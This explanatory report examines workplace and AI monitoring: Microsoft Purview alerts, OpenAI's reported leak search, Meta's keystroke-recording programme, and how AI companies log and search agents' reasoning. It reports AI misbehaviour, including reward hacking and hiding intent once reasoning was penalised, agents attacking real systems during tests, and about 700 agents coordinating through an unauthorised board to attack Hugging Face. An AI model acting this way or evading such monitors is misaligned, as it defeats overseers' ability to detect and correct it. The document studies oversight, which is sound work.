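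Purview uses thresholds and triggering events to filter out many flags before it raises an alert, so these percentages don't estimate its accuracy. Security teams still lack time to review every alert. Borges cites a Microsoft survey in which organisations received an average of 66 data security alerts a day and had time to review 63% of them, leaving about 24 unread. Microsoft responded by adding a second automated check, an AI triage agent that ranks alerts so that people read the most serious ones first. This may spare many innocent employees from having a person read their alerts. However, the agent's dashboard shows real names on the alerts it prioritises, even when pseudonyms are turned on, so those employees lose some of their protection.

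### Agents as insiders

Microsoft's comparison of agents with human insiders gets several things right. Agents, like employees, need legitimate access to do their work, so a security team cannot keep them out and has to look for unusual behaviour instead. An agent with its own account also leaves its own trail, so an investigator is less likely to blame an employee for files the agent opened. Microsoft has also adapted the employee version for agents, since none of the agent triggers depends on a performance review.

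The comparison works best for an agent that acts for nobody in particular, such as one that processes invoices overnight. Its usual activity doesn't depend on one person's habits, so a sudden change probably means something has gone wrong with the agent. When an agent works for one named person, its activity reflects her habits. If it suddenly opens forty emails about her manager, its risk score reflects a change in her life. Purview shows users and agents in separate sections, which makes this connection easy to overlook.

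An investigator also can't learn much from the label about who is responsible. If her agent sent those forty emails to an unknown address, she might have told it to, an outsider might have hidden instructions in a message it read, or the colleague who built it might have given it too much access. The investigator can't tell which of these happened from the agent's risk score and has to look at her conversation with it, so she may become a suspect because of something the agent did.

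Monitoring can also deter an employee from copying files if she knows that someone could notice. An employer cannot discipline an agent, but changing what an agent can do is much easier than changing a person. The data loss prevention rules that Ranganathan describes can stop an agent from opening labelled files or sending sensitive information outside the company. When an employer needs to investigate an agent that works for a named person, it should treat the alert as one about that person from the start, with the same pseudonym and the same limits on who can read the text.

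## Staff monitoring at OpenAI and Meta for leaks and for training data

Purview checks employees and AI agents for much the same reason, to stop data leaks. AI companies' use of staff data helps show how far people's acceptance of monitoring depends on its purpose. OpenAI's security staff have reportedly searched employees' messages with a version of ChatGPT to find out who was talking to journalists. Meta recorded what its US employees typed and clicked to train AI agents. More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme, and Meta suspended it in June 2026 after an engineer found that staff across the company could access the recordings. Some of the protest was about the purpose, but much was about what the software recorded and the lack of choice.

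### OpenAI's reported search for leakers

Palazzolo's *Source*, a February 2026 report for the technology news site The Information, cites one unnamed person who said OpenAI's security staff look for leakers using a custom version of ChatGPT with access to Slack (the company's chat service), email and documents. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, when an article about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, the security team feeds the text into the system, which looks for files or chat channels that contain the published information, checks who had access to them, and suggests possible sources.

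That person is the account's only source. The Decoder includes no response from OpenAI and says it is unclear whether the method has caught anyone. It suggests the tool may be based on an agent OpenAI's engineers had recently presented, which lets employees analyse company data by asking questions in ordinary language.

Palazzolo reports in *The Enterprise Data War Hits OpenAI* that, according to former employees, everyone at the 3,000-person company uses Slack constantly to discuss work, so a search of Slack there covers a great deal. Suppose an article quotes a planning document that 200 of those people could open. The search would make most of the company unlikely suspects, which would benefit anyone a manager might otherwise suspect on a hunch. But if one person leaked the document, the search would also put 199 innocent people on a list of possible sources. The list couldn't show who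 spoke to the reporter, and it would leave out anyone who had heard about the document over lunch.

The FDA could see only what a few scientists did after it installed its software, whereas OpenAI's reported search covers the whole company's past messages. The same search would identify an employee who told a journalist about a safety problem and one who leaked a product plan. OpenAI could reduce the risk of exposing whistleblowers by having the software return only the matching file and a list of people who had opened it, and by requiring a lawyer's approval before anyone read their messages. The Decoder doesn't mention any such limits.

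### What Meta recorded

Meta announced its Model Capability Initiative (MCI) to staff in April 2026. According to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), the software would run on US employees' computers, capture mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and take occasional snapshots of the screen. Meta said in the announcement that its AI models needed to improve at things people do easily, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts.

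RTÉ lists Google, LinkedIn, Wikipedia, GitHub and Slack among the websites. eWeek's *Leaked Audio Reveals Why Meta Tracked Employees Before Layoffs* adds Gmail, Google's chat service, the code editor VSCode and an internal Meta tool called Metamate.

Employees worried that the software might pick up their health or financial information from Gmail. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, confirmed that Gmail was an approved context and suggested that anyone with concerns avoid checking personal email on a work computer. When an employee asked about opting out, Bosworth replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop."

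Meta did not install MCI on European employees' computers, which Platformer attributes to Europe's privacy laws and worker protections. On 29 May, Paul and Sterling of Reuters reported that MCI was collecting data from more than 200 apps and websites. Meta had also told staff that MCI would capture emails and chat messages that people abroad sent to US colleagues, so European employees were not fully exempt. For example, MCI could record a message from an employee in Dublin when a colleague in California opened it.

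Meta said it would separate the data from information that identified employees, so it could not look up or delete one person's records. Removing names gives some protection, but here it also took away a right to deletion that European law normally provides. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group NOYB, told Paul and Sterling that feeding an employee's chat into an AI model was incompatible with the company's original purpose for collecting it. Meta told the Irish data protection regulator that neither EU employees' data nor the recording of screen content fell within the tool's "primary purpose". Even if that is true, the GDPR also covers personal data that a company collects without needing it.

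### Meta's case for the programme

Meta faced a real technical problem in training agents. Models can learn to write from text on the web, but the web contains few records of people filling in, say, an expenses form click by click. Alexandr Wang, who later became head of Meta's superintelligence team, said in a 2024 interview quoted by Platformer that no pool of valuable data for training agents was "just sitting around anywhere".

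One alternative is to pay contractors for the data. RTÉ describes reports that OpenAI asked contractors to upload real files from their past and current jobs, which could expose other employers' documents. Meta, by contrast, proposed to record its own employees on its own computers. At a staff meeting that IBTimes UK's *Viral Zuckerberg Leaked Audio Adds New Twist to Meta Layoffs* dates to 30 April, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that models "learn from watching really smart people do things" and that Meta's employees were on average more intelligent than the contractors it could hire. Turner reports in *Meta Gives Workers Pause Button on Controversial Tracking Tool* that Zuckerberg also assured staff that no person was reviewing the data and that Meta was not using it for "surveillance or performance tracking".

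If Meta kept to those terms, MCI posed less risk to individual employees than a leak search does. A security team searches messages to identify a leaker, who may then lose their job. Meta can train a model to use menus without knowing who clicked on them. Meta also told its staff about the programme, whereas the public learned of OpenAI's searches from an anonymous source.

The case is weaker on necessity. To teach a model to use dropdown menus, Meta could have recorded volunteers, or contractors working in test accounts full of fake emails. Staged work might be less varied than real work, but it would not contain anyone's medical results. Meta also understated its aims in the announcement, because it wanted agents that could do much more than use menus. In a separate memo that week, Bosworth described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them,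 and a Meta spokesman acknowledged to Reuters that MCI's data would help train such agents.

Many employees disliked that larger aim. Meta confirmed in the week of the announcement that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce. Better privacy protection would not reassure employees who feared they were training their replacements, because anonymous recordings could be just as useful for that training.

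### The protest and the June exposure

Employees handed out flyers at several US offices and promoted an online petition. Some disabled the software through their device settings, and others repeatedly ignored its request for consent, according to heise online's *After protests*. That consent seems to have meant little if nobody could opt out. Employees also complained that the software drained laptop batteries and, for some people working from home, used up a month's internet allowance within days.

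On 2 June Meta made some concessions. New controls let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and request exemptions, Paul reports in *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns* (2026). Those who could request an exemption included employees who handled sensitive material or had limited bandwidth at home, according to heise online. Meta also said that the software would summarise activity instead of recording the exact words people typed, and that only a few engineers could see the raw data.

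Employees could pause the monitoring before opening a payslip, but this was less useful for messages that arrived unexpectedly. The people who sent those messages had no way to pause it.

Within weeks of Meta's assurance about access, an engineer found that anyone inside the company could open databases of MCI recordings (Ticong, 2026, *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed*). Stephane Kasriel, the vice president who had announced the June changes, said that Meta discovered the problem on 18 June and dealt with it within four hours, but that the first fix did not hold. Reuters' *Meta to pause internal mouse-tracking tech while examining data security issues* (2026) reports that internal documents listed the exposed data as including "full prompts and transcriptions, private conversations, people & performance data". Meta began pausing the programme on 22 June. It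 said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data.

Zuckerberg had told staff that content was "stripped out as much as is possible", which is hard to reconcile with the collection of full prompts and private conversations. MCI could have picked up the performance data by recording managers' screens as they worked on appraisals, so its presence on the list does not show that Meta was using MCI to assess its staff. Still, the list shows that a promise about how data will be used gives people little protection if the company cannot control who has access to it. If the employee in the mailbox example had worked for Meta in the US, MCI could have recorded her complaint as she dictated it to her agent, and in June her manager could have opened the recording.

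The programme was still suspended in mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta had indicated that taking part would be optional if MCI returned, but had not said whether it had already trained models on the data. This matters because deleting a recording is much easier than removing its influence from a trained model.

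### How much the purpose matters

Most of the objections from Meta's staff would also have applied to a security tool that recorded the same things, because passwords, immigration documents and credit card details are just as sensitive when a company records them to catch thieves. The fear of training a replacement was different because it came directly from the tracking's purpose, which was to train AI. GMX's *Meta pauses employee tracking programme* (2026) relays one worker's comment to the BBC that many colleagues supported the effort to improve Meta's AI but objected to how the company had introduced the tracking. One worker's impression is weak evidence about a large workforce, but it is consistent with the staff's complaints.

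OpenAI is a poor control for this comparison. Reports of its leak searches describe no staff protest, but employees may not have known about the searches, and objecting could have made them look like leakers. The two companies also collected different data, and they differed in whether employees expected to lose their jobs to what the monitoring produced.

A meta-analysis of 94 independent samples by Daniel Ravid and colleagues found almost no correlation between monitoring and performance (−0.01) and a small positive correlation between monitoring and stress (0.11). The latter is equivalent to about 1% of the variation in stress between people, and it appeared whatever form the monitoring took. Workers had better attitudes when employers monitored them openly and less invasively.

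Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) reached similar results in a meta-analysis of 70 samples. Monitoring had a correlation of −0.10 with job satisfaction, 0.11 with stress, −0.01 with performance and 0.09 with counterproductive behaviour, such as deliberately working slowly. The two meta-analyses draw on much of the same literature, so their results are only partly independent. Both average over many kinds of monitoring, so reactions to something like MCI may be much stronger than these averages.

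The lack of a performance benefit doesn't weaken Meta's argument, because the company wanted to improve its models, not its staff's performance. But monitoring could still harm staff, and changes in their behaviour could spoil the data. An anonymous source quoted in LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers' clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026) predicted that employees would do most of their real computer work on other devices. Bankers did something similar when their firms recorded only the approved channels. Such evasion would hurt Meta more than an employer that only wants to deter theft, because Meta wanted recordings of ordinary work.

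In one experiment by Schlund and Zitek (2024), 814 people imagined working in a call centre under surveillance by a person or an algorithm. Participants felt they had less autonomy under the algorithm and were more inclined to resist it. Both reactions were weaker when the algorithm's stated purpose was to help workers develop rather than to evaluate them. So the stated purpose can change how people react to the same monitoring, at least when they are only imagining it.

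OpenAI and Meta monitored staff for purposes that the experiment did not test. A leak search resembles evaluation but carries a harsher penalty. Meta's programme was developmental in a sense, but it trained a model that might take work from the employee being monitored. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect that staff who accept monitoring for security would accept it for training AI, or the reverse.

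### Function creep and new collection

Jean Gan, head of legal compliance at a logistics company, argues in a post quoted by LeadDev that employers could already see staff activity for security, IT support or compliance, and that with MCI, Meta was turning it into training data. Gan says that changing the purpose of such access usually requires a new legal basis as well as an email to staff.

Meta installed new software that was intended from the start to record keystrokes and clicks for training. Its programme is therefore mostly new data collection rather than function creep, which would have meant only reusing existing records. The programme relied on habits created by security tools, as employees were used to being monitored on company laptops and managers were used to approving such software. When staff asked what sort of privacy review MCI had passed, Bosworth answered, "the usual kind?"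 Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that companies had historically used keystroke logging and screenshots to look for misconduct or activity unrelated to work.

Meta may have attached MCI to its existing data security software. Paul and Sterling report that a Meta employee reached this conclusion after analysing MCI's log files with the help of Claude. According to the analysis, this gave MCI access to the text employees copied and pasted, the web addresses they visited and their changes to code, which it then stored unencrypted. Other employees replicated the analysis. A Meta spokesman called its conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to address the specific claims. The exposure in June makes the claim about unencrypted storage more credible, but it doesn't show where the data came from.

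| Data | Original purpose | Later or added use | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Slack messages, emails and documents | Everyday work | Finding a journalist's source | Function creep |
| OpenAI's access logs | Probably security | Finding a journalist's source | Much the same purpose |
| Meta employees' keystrokes, clicks and screenshots under MCI | Training AI agents | None that Meta has acknowledged | New collection |
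| Messages to US staff from colleagues abroad | Everyday work | Training AI agents | Function creep through a new collection |
| Data from Meta's security software, if the employee's analysis is right | Security | Training AI agents | Function creep |

OpenAI's case is mild function creep if its staff policy already says that security staff may search work messages, as many companies' policies do. The larger change may be that searching now takes much less work. Before language models, an investigator would have needed good keywords and a lot of time to compare a news story with everything 3,000 people had written. With ChatGPT, a company can run that search after every story without collecting anything new.

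The two companies therefore need different safeguards. OpenAI could set rules for when security staff may search old messages, and delete messages that nobody needs any more. Before installing MCI, Meta needed to decide whether recording real work was necessary, and to ask the people it would record for their consent. An optional programme would let US employees choose whether to be recorded, but a colleague in Dublin who wrote to a volunteer would still have no choice.

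## Logs of AI agents' reasoning inside AI companies

AI companies monitor their own agents as well as their staff, because those agents do sensitive work such as writing security code and helping to train new models. Developers check the agents' actions and often read their chains of thought, which can reveal misbehaviour that the actions alone do not. The chains of thought can also contain private facts about people that the agent has repeated or inferred. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, found a security incident with the help of stored records after missing it for about seven months. The incident happened during a test, so it supports keeping records of tests more than it supports keeping records of everything employees ask an agent to do.

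### What the reasoning adds to a record of actions

In training, a company rewards a model for results, such as code that passes its tests. Sometimes a model earns the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Few reviewers could find one planted shortcut by reading 10,000 lines of finished code.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an experiment in which one model had to make all the tests pass in partly finished software projects, while a second model, GPT-4o, looked for cheating. GPT-4o caught far more cheating when it could see the first model's reasoning as well as its actions. The first model often stated its plan outright in its reasoning, in phrases such as "Let's hack".

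The researchers then tried to train the model not to cheat by lowering its reward whenever GPT-4o flagged its reasoning. The model cheated less and completed more tasks honestly, but GPT-4o missed almost all of the remaining cheating because the reasoning no longer revealed the intent. GPT-4o saw only the reasoning in this part of the experiment, so a monitor that also checked the actions would probably have done better. OpenAI advised developers not to put strong training pressure on the reasoning of their most advanced models.

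When a developer penalises a model for what its reasoning shows, training favours whatever reasoning escapes the penalty. This resembles bankers' move to private apps once their firms recorded the approved channels, although a model doesn't need to fear punishment for it to happen. A developer can therefore read the reasoning to find and fix a faulty training task, but using it to score the model makes the record less reliable. Limiting the reuse of reasoning logs protects the quality of the evidence, whereas European privacy law limits the reuse of staff data to protect the staff.

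The idea has wide support among developers. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the UK government were among those who backed *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which called readable reasoning a "unique opportunity for AI safety". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed norms in January 2026. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) asks developers to publish tests of how readable their models' reasoning is and, other things being equal, not to train that reasoning to "look nice".

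Even a company that accepts this norm can break it by accident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had used the chain of thought for training in a fraction of its runs. The company traced the problem to several misconfigurations, and in April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system.

### How well monitoring works now

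OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) tested the method more broadly, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some evaluations made one change to a task, such as adding a hint, and tested whether a monitor could identify from the reasoning why the model's behaviour had changed. Others used problems with only a few valid solutions and tested whether the monitor could identify which one the model had followed. A third group measured a property of the result, such as whether the model had cheated, and tested whether the monitor could predict it.

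In almost every setting, monitoring the reasoning worked much better than monitoring only actions and answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. The method did badly on one test of sycophancy, in which a model adjusts its behaviour to please the user. OpenAI also found that it could sometimes replace a large model with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model was easier to monitor and almost as capable, but it needed more computing power. OpenAI calls this extra computing power a "monitorability tax".

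Two of OpenAI's large training runs showed no meaningful loss of monitorability, but the company was less optimistic a year later. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models solve problems without writing out any reasoning, and how much they can control the content of their reasoning. Better base models could do more without written reasoning, and some kinds of training gave models more control over it. The researchers call these measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

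The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before their release, published similar findings on 2 December 2026 in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). AISI had warned in May that the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode, and then tracked the properties that make models possible to monitor. The paper reports that many of those properties are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". AISI does not sell models, so it has less reason than a developer to downplay or exaggerate the problem.

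This decline could also weaken the case for storing reasoning. Text that reveals less about what a model intends is less useful for safety, but the private facts in it may be as sensitive as before.

### Private facts that the answer leaves out

In the mailbox example, the agent inferred from hospital appointments that the employee was ill. It might not mention this in the complaint it drafts, but the inference would still be in its reasoning.

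*Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) measured how often private information appears in AI models' reasoning. The researchers tested 13 models as personal assistants, using profiles of 20 invented people. Each profile contained 26 facts, such as name, age and health conditions. They asked the models whether to share each fact in each of eight situations, such as booking a restaurant table or a medical appointment, which made 4,160 prompts. They also told the models to write placeholders in their reasoning instead of the real details.

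The eight reasoning models rarely followed that instruction. DeepSeek-R1 did best, using placeholders in about 5% of its reasoning traces, while the others used them in about 1% or fewer. For most models, private facts appeared in roughly half of the traces, with a range of 19% to 78% across all eight.

When models reasoned for longer, their answers leaked private facts less often, but their reasoning contained such facts more often. In a smaller test, the researchers made three models reason for 1,050 tokens, or pieces of text, instead of 175. On average, the share of answers without a leak rose by about 10 percentage points, while the share of reasoning traces with private facts rose by about 12 points. A company that checked only the answers would conclude that privacy had improved.

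All of these facts were already in the prompts. If a log includes the prompt, someone who reads the whole log learns nothing new when the reasoning repeats a fact from it. The repetition matters more if the company deletes prompts sooner than reasoning, or lets different people read the two. The study counted repeated facts, not new inferences such as the guess about the employee's illness, which may exist nowhere else.

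Newer work covers records about third parties like the two colleagues in the mailbox example. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) reports tests of four families of models with a reasoning mode. In 3% to 49% of complete replies, protected information appeared only in the reasoning. Turning on reasoning reduced leaks in Qwen3 8B's answers from 55% to 42%, but 65% of its replies leaked something in either the answer or the reasoning. Olmo 3 7B Think repeated protected records in up to 32% of replies to questions unrelated to personal data. These are small models, so the rates may differ for the large ones that companies use as agents.

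Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference. Most of them also reasoned in English, sometimes translating German, French or Italian records. A filter that searches a log for the original wording could therefore miss a sensitive passage.

Green and colleagues found that forcing private facts out of the reasoning made the models less useful. A company could instead redact the stored copy after the agent finishes its task. This would not affect the agent's work, but it could remove details an investigator later needs.

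### Who can see the raw reasoning

When a model runs on its provider's computers, the provider can see all of its reasoning, but the deployer and the user see only what the provider passes on. In its March 2025 paper, OpenAI acknowledged that unrestricted reasoning might be unfit to show to users because it could break the company's content policies. OpenAI suggested that a separate model could write a summary or a cleaned-up version for them.

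Some providers have given access to their models' full reasoning. In its December 2025 tests, OpenAI compared its own models with three such models from other developers: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small version of DeepSeek R1. Anyone can download the Kimi and DeepSeek models, and a deployer that runs one on its own computers can store all the reasoning without sending any of it to the developer.

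If the employee's agent uses a hosted model that returns only summaries of its reasoning, her employer's log may not contain the inference that she is ill, but the provider's log may. This gives her some protection from her employer, but a company she has no direct relationship with may hold a guess about her health that she cannot see or correct.

Hiding the reasoning is an unreliable safeguard. Green and colleagues give an example in which DeepSeek-R1 correctly refused to share a user's age with a restaurant, but then kept reasoning in its answer and stated the age. They also found that outsiders could get a model to reveal its reasoning.

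### The case for logging all internal use

AI companies often use their most capable models internally before they release them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argues in *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* that companies should log all of this use, analyse the logs for signs of scheming by the AI, and follow up anything worrying. He calls this the minimum, and expects companies will soon also need live controls to stop the most urgent problems.

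Adler's main reason is that these models do work that the companies' own safety depends on, such as writing security-critical code and analysing the results of safety tests. A model that misbehaved could weaken the controls meant to contain it. He compares an AI company with a biology lab, where a failure inside the building can harm people outside it. A carmaker, by contrast, can test a prototype on its own grounds without endangering the public. One reader on the forum LessWrong thought test flights of a new aircraft would be a better comparison. Adler replied that he also wanted to convey that a company might not be able to undo a breach of containment.

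Adler based his view that internal use is largely unmonitored on a review of public materials, so companies may have been monitoring more than they disclosed. The argument for records holds either way, because if an agent changes a company's security code and nobody keeps a record, investigators may be unable to find out why.

Companies still have reasons to hesitate. A complete log would gather research plans, unreleased results and source code in one place, making it valuable to a thief or a competitor. Lawyers and regulators could demand it. People would also have to investigate the alerts, and they can misjudge them. At Anthropic, human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

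Staff privacy is another reason, because when engineers do most of their work through agents, a log of internal AI use is nearly a log of their working day. A security team could search it to find a journalist's source, much as OpenAI's security staff reportedly search Slack. Employees who expected this might take awkward questions to a private chatbot instead, and the company would lose the records it wanted.

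These are better reasons for restricting access than for keeping no log. If access were limited in the way Chan and colleagues propose, a company would still know which files an agent had changed, but an investigator would open the employee's conversation only after something had gone wrong.

### What Anthropic records of its staff's AI use

Anthropic has published more than most companies about its internal monitoring. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes heavy internal use of its model Claude Opus 4.6 for coding, producing data and other agent work, both with and without a person operating it. The report lists several kinds of monitoring, including automatic "offline" checks, which run after the event, on staff's use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It also lists informal monitoring during ordinary use, checks on proposed code changes and security monitoring.

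In August, offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters, according to rud.is (2026), a personal blog that examined Anthropic's next risk report. On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its most advanced models. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

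The checks look for misbehaviour by Claude, but a coding session also includes the employee's requests. The 31 August announcement explains the security reasons at length but does not discuss employees' privacy. It doesn't specify who may open a flagged session, how long the company keeps it, or whether a manager could use it in an appraisal. Anthropic may have internal rules on all of this. If it published them, other employers could copy the safeguards along with the monitoring.

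Anthropic has also shared some information about staff use of AI with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which reviewed the company's claims about how much AI was speeding up its research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied some results of its internal monitoring for signs of such a speed-up, the questions from a staff survey on using its models, and details of follow-up with participants. An outside evaluator needs evidence of this kind to check the company's claims. But if the company kept its measurements of AI speed-up under researchers' names, it could also use them to measure individual researchers.

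According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic also gave its AI model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft of the August report left out or misrepresented what the company knew. After 24 minutes, Claude called the section it reviewed largely faithful, but criticised one part as too reassuring and objected to the complete redaction of an important incident. Anthropic published the criticisms.

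OpenAI reportedly used much the same kind of access to find out which employee had leaked information. Anthropic used it to check whether it was being honest with the public, which is much easier to defend. But Claude's published review revealed that senior people had disagreed about raising the company's risk rating. It named nobody, but those people probably hadn't expected their discussion to become public.

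### Two searches of stored records

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic found these incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a batch that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

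Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records of tests, training runs and the work of subagents (agents that carry out part of another agent's task). Software picked out the 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic already knew about the four, so the wider search was useful mainly as evidence that there were no more. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* wrongly suggests that Anthropic needed the search to find them.

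Reviewing all 9.2 million transcripts would have been impractical for a human team. One person spending a minute on each would need more than 80 years of full-time work, and a minute would be too short for runs like those in the four incidents, which each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

The January incident is a good argument for keeping records for a long time, because nobody knew what to look for when it happened. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, the minimum period in the EU's AI Act for logs of high-risk systems, it would have lost the record of this incident before August. But a record of an agent attacking a test target contains little about anyone's private life, so the incident does not show that the company needs to keep an engineer's conversations with a coding agent for as long.

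The written reasoning was also less reliable than Anthropic first thought. In July, Anthropic concluded that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation, a belief often stated in their reasoning. In September, it withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have made strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". For the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, researchers reran parts of the task with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model generally kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task.

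A new offline monitor that reads reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably in tests. Blocking the agent's internet access would have protected the victims of this kind of incident better than any log of its reasoning.

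The second search concerned people who worked for Anthropic's contractors, testing the company's models and rating their answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms these workers used. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the recording of exchanges the filters would have flagged, so reviewers received no alerts.

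The raw transcripts survived, however. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the workers had typed, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations contained information with both harmful and legitimate uses.

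| | Cybersecurity tests | Contractors' exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Records searched | About 481 million transcripts | About 133 million exchanges |
| How Anthropic searched | Software picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed | Claude read everything people typed and flagged 1,197 transcripts; staff read 92 |
| Result | The four known incidents, and none as serious | No clearly concerning misuse |
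| Longest delay before discovery | About seven months | About eleven months |

The contractor search is more encouraging for privacy than its size suggests. People looking for one specific danger read 92 transcripts from a collection that covered 50,000 workers. The workers were also paid to produce text for Anthropic to study, so they had less reason to expect privacy than an employee writing a complaint.

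But nobody was checking the records during those eleven months, so they did nothing to protect the public. Anthropic wrote that the discovery raised the likelihood of similar problems it did not know about. In April, an outside tip revealed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models, including Claude Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. The flaw had been open for several weeks before Anthropic found out, but Anthropic then contained the problem within 90 minutes.

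### What outside investigators can see

A company that searches only its own records can overlook failures or choose which ones to disclose. In August 2026, METR published an investigation of a July incident at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board during a cybersecurity test, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

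METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes unusually deep access. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They received more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts with the raw reasoning. OpenAI first planned two days on site, but invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps.

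OpenAI controlled much of the process. It chose the dates the investigation covered, which left out earlier incidents in training and a later breach of its own systems. It could remove non-public information from the published report. To protect its intellectual property, it also limited quotations of raw reasoning to thirty snippets, compared with more than a hundred in the investigators' private report to OpenAI. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the published report noted it.

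METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It also acknowledged that it needs good relations with AI companies, and that the risk of discouraging them from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of its wording. The investigators had full access to the transcripts, but there was too much text for them to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

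Anthropic agreed to broader terms for METR's investigation of its own incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. Collecting records for METR had already led Anthropic to find the missed batch of transcripts.

According to The Decoder, METR also wants to run the models involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour. This seems reasonable for records of tests, where the agents' targets are mostly fictional. But when the records show employees' own use of agents, each outside investigator is another reader the employees did not expect. A company could give METR the agent's actions and reasoning with employees' names and unrelated conversations removed, and let it ask for more when a case requires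 it.

### What companies must report about internal use

The strongest US rules on internal use are in California. Since January 2026, the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. The law does not require them to keep complete logs of what their staff do with AI, or to hand over the logs they have.

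The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The Next Web reports that OpenAI has asked the US Congress to require prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. The article points out that such duties begin only once a company knows about an incident. A company that keeps no records, or never searches them, may have nothing to report. Requiring companies to keep records of high-risk tests for a year and check them would partly fix this, and would involve much less information about employees than logging all internal use.

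SB 53 also protects employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers to the authorities, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. If one of those employees used the company's agent to draft a report, a complete log of internal use would contain the draft and the employee's name.

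## The 2026 dispute over who stores and reads business customers' AI logs

AI companies decide how to log their own staff's use of AI. Logs of business customers' use also contain the customers' secrets, and in 2026 AI providers and their customers disagreed over who should hold those logs. In June, Anthropic began keeping conversations with its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers with a zero data retention agreement. Many banks and other regulated firms objected. By the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to offer systems that check for misuse while the customer controls the records. The customer's employees gain no control over the records, and an alert about what one of them typed may now go straight to their employer.

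### Why Anthropic stopped offering zero retention

Under zero data retention, an AI provider agrees not to keep prompts and outputs after processing a request. Software can still check each request as it arrives, but nobody can review it later. The arrangement appeals to hospitals and law firms because it leaves no stored records for thieves to steal.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic withdrew the zero-retention option for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day retention period for these models on every platform, including the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Only organisations with zero retention had to change anything, because Anthropic already stored conversations from its consumer plans and its chat app for businesses. Those organisations could keep using other Claude models without retention, and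 could allow storage in one workspace while leaving the others unchanged.

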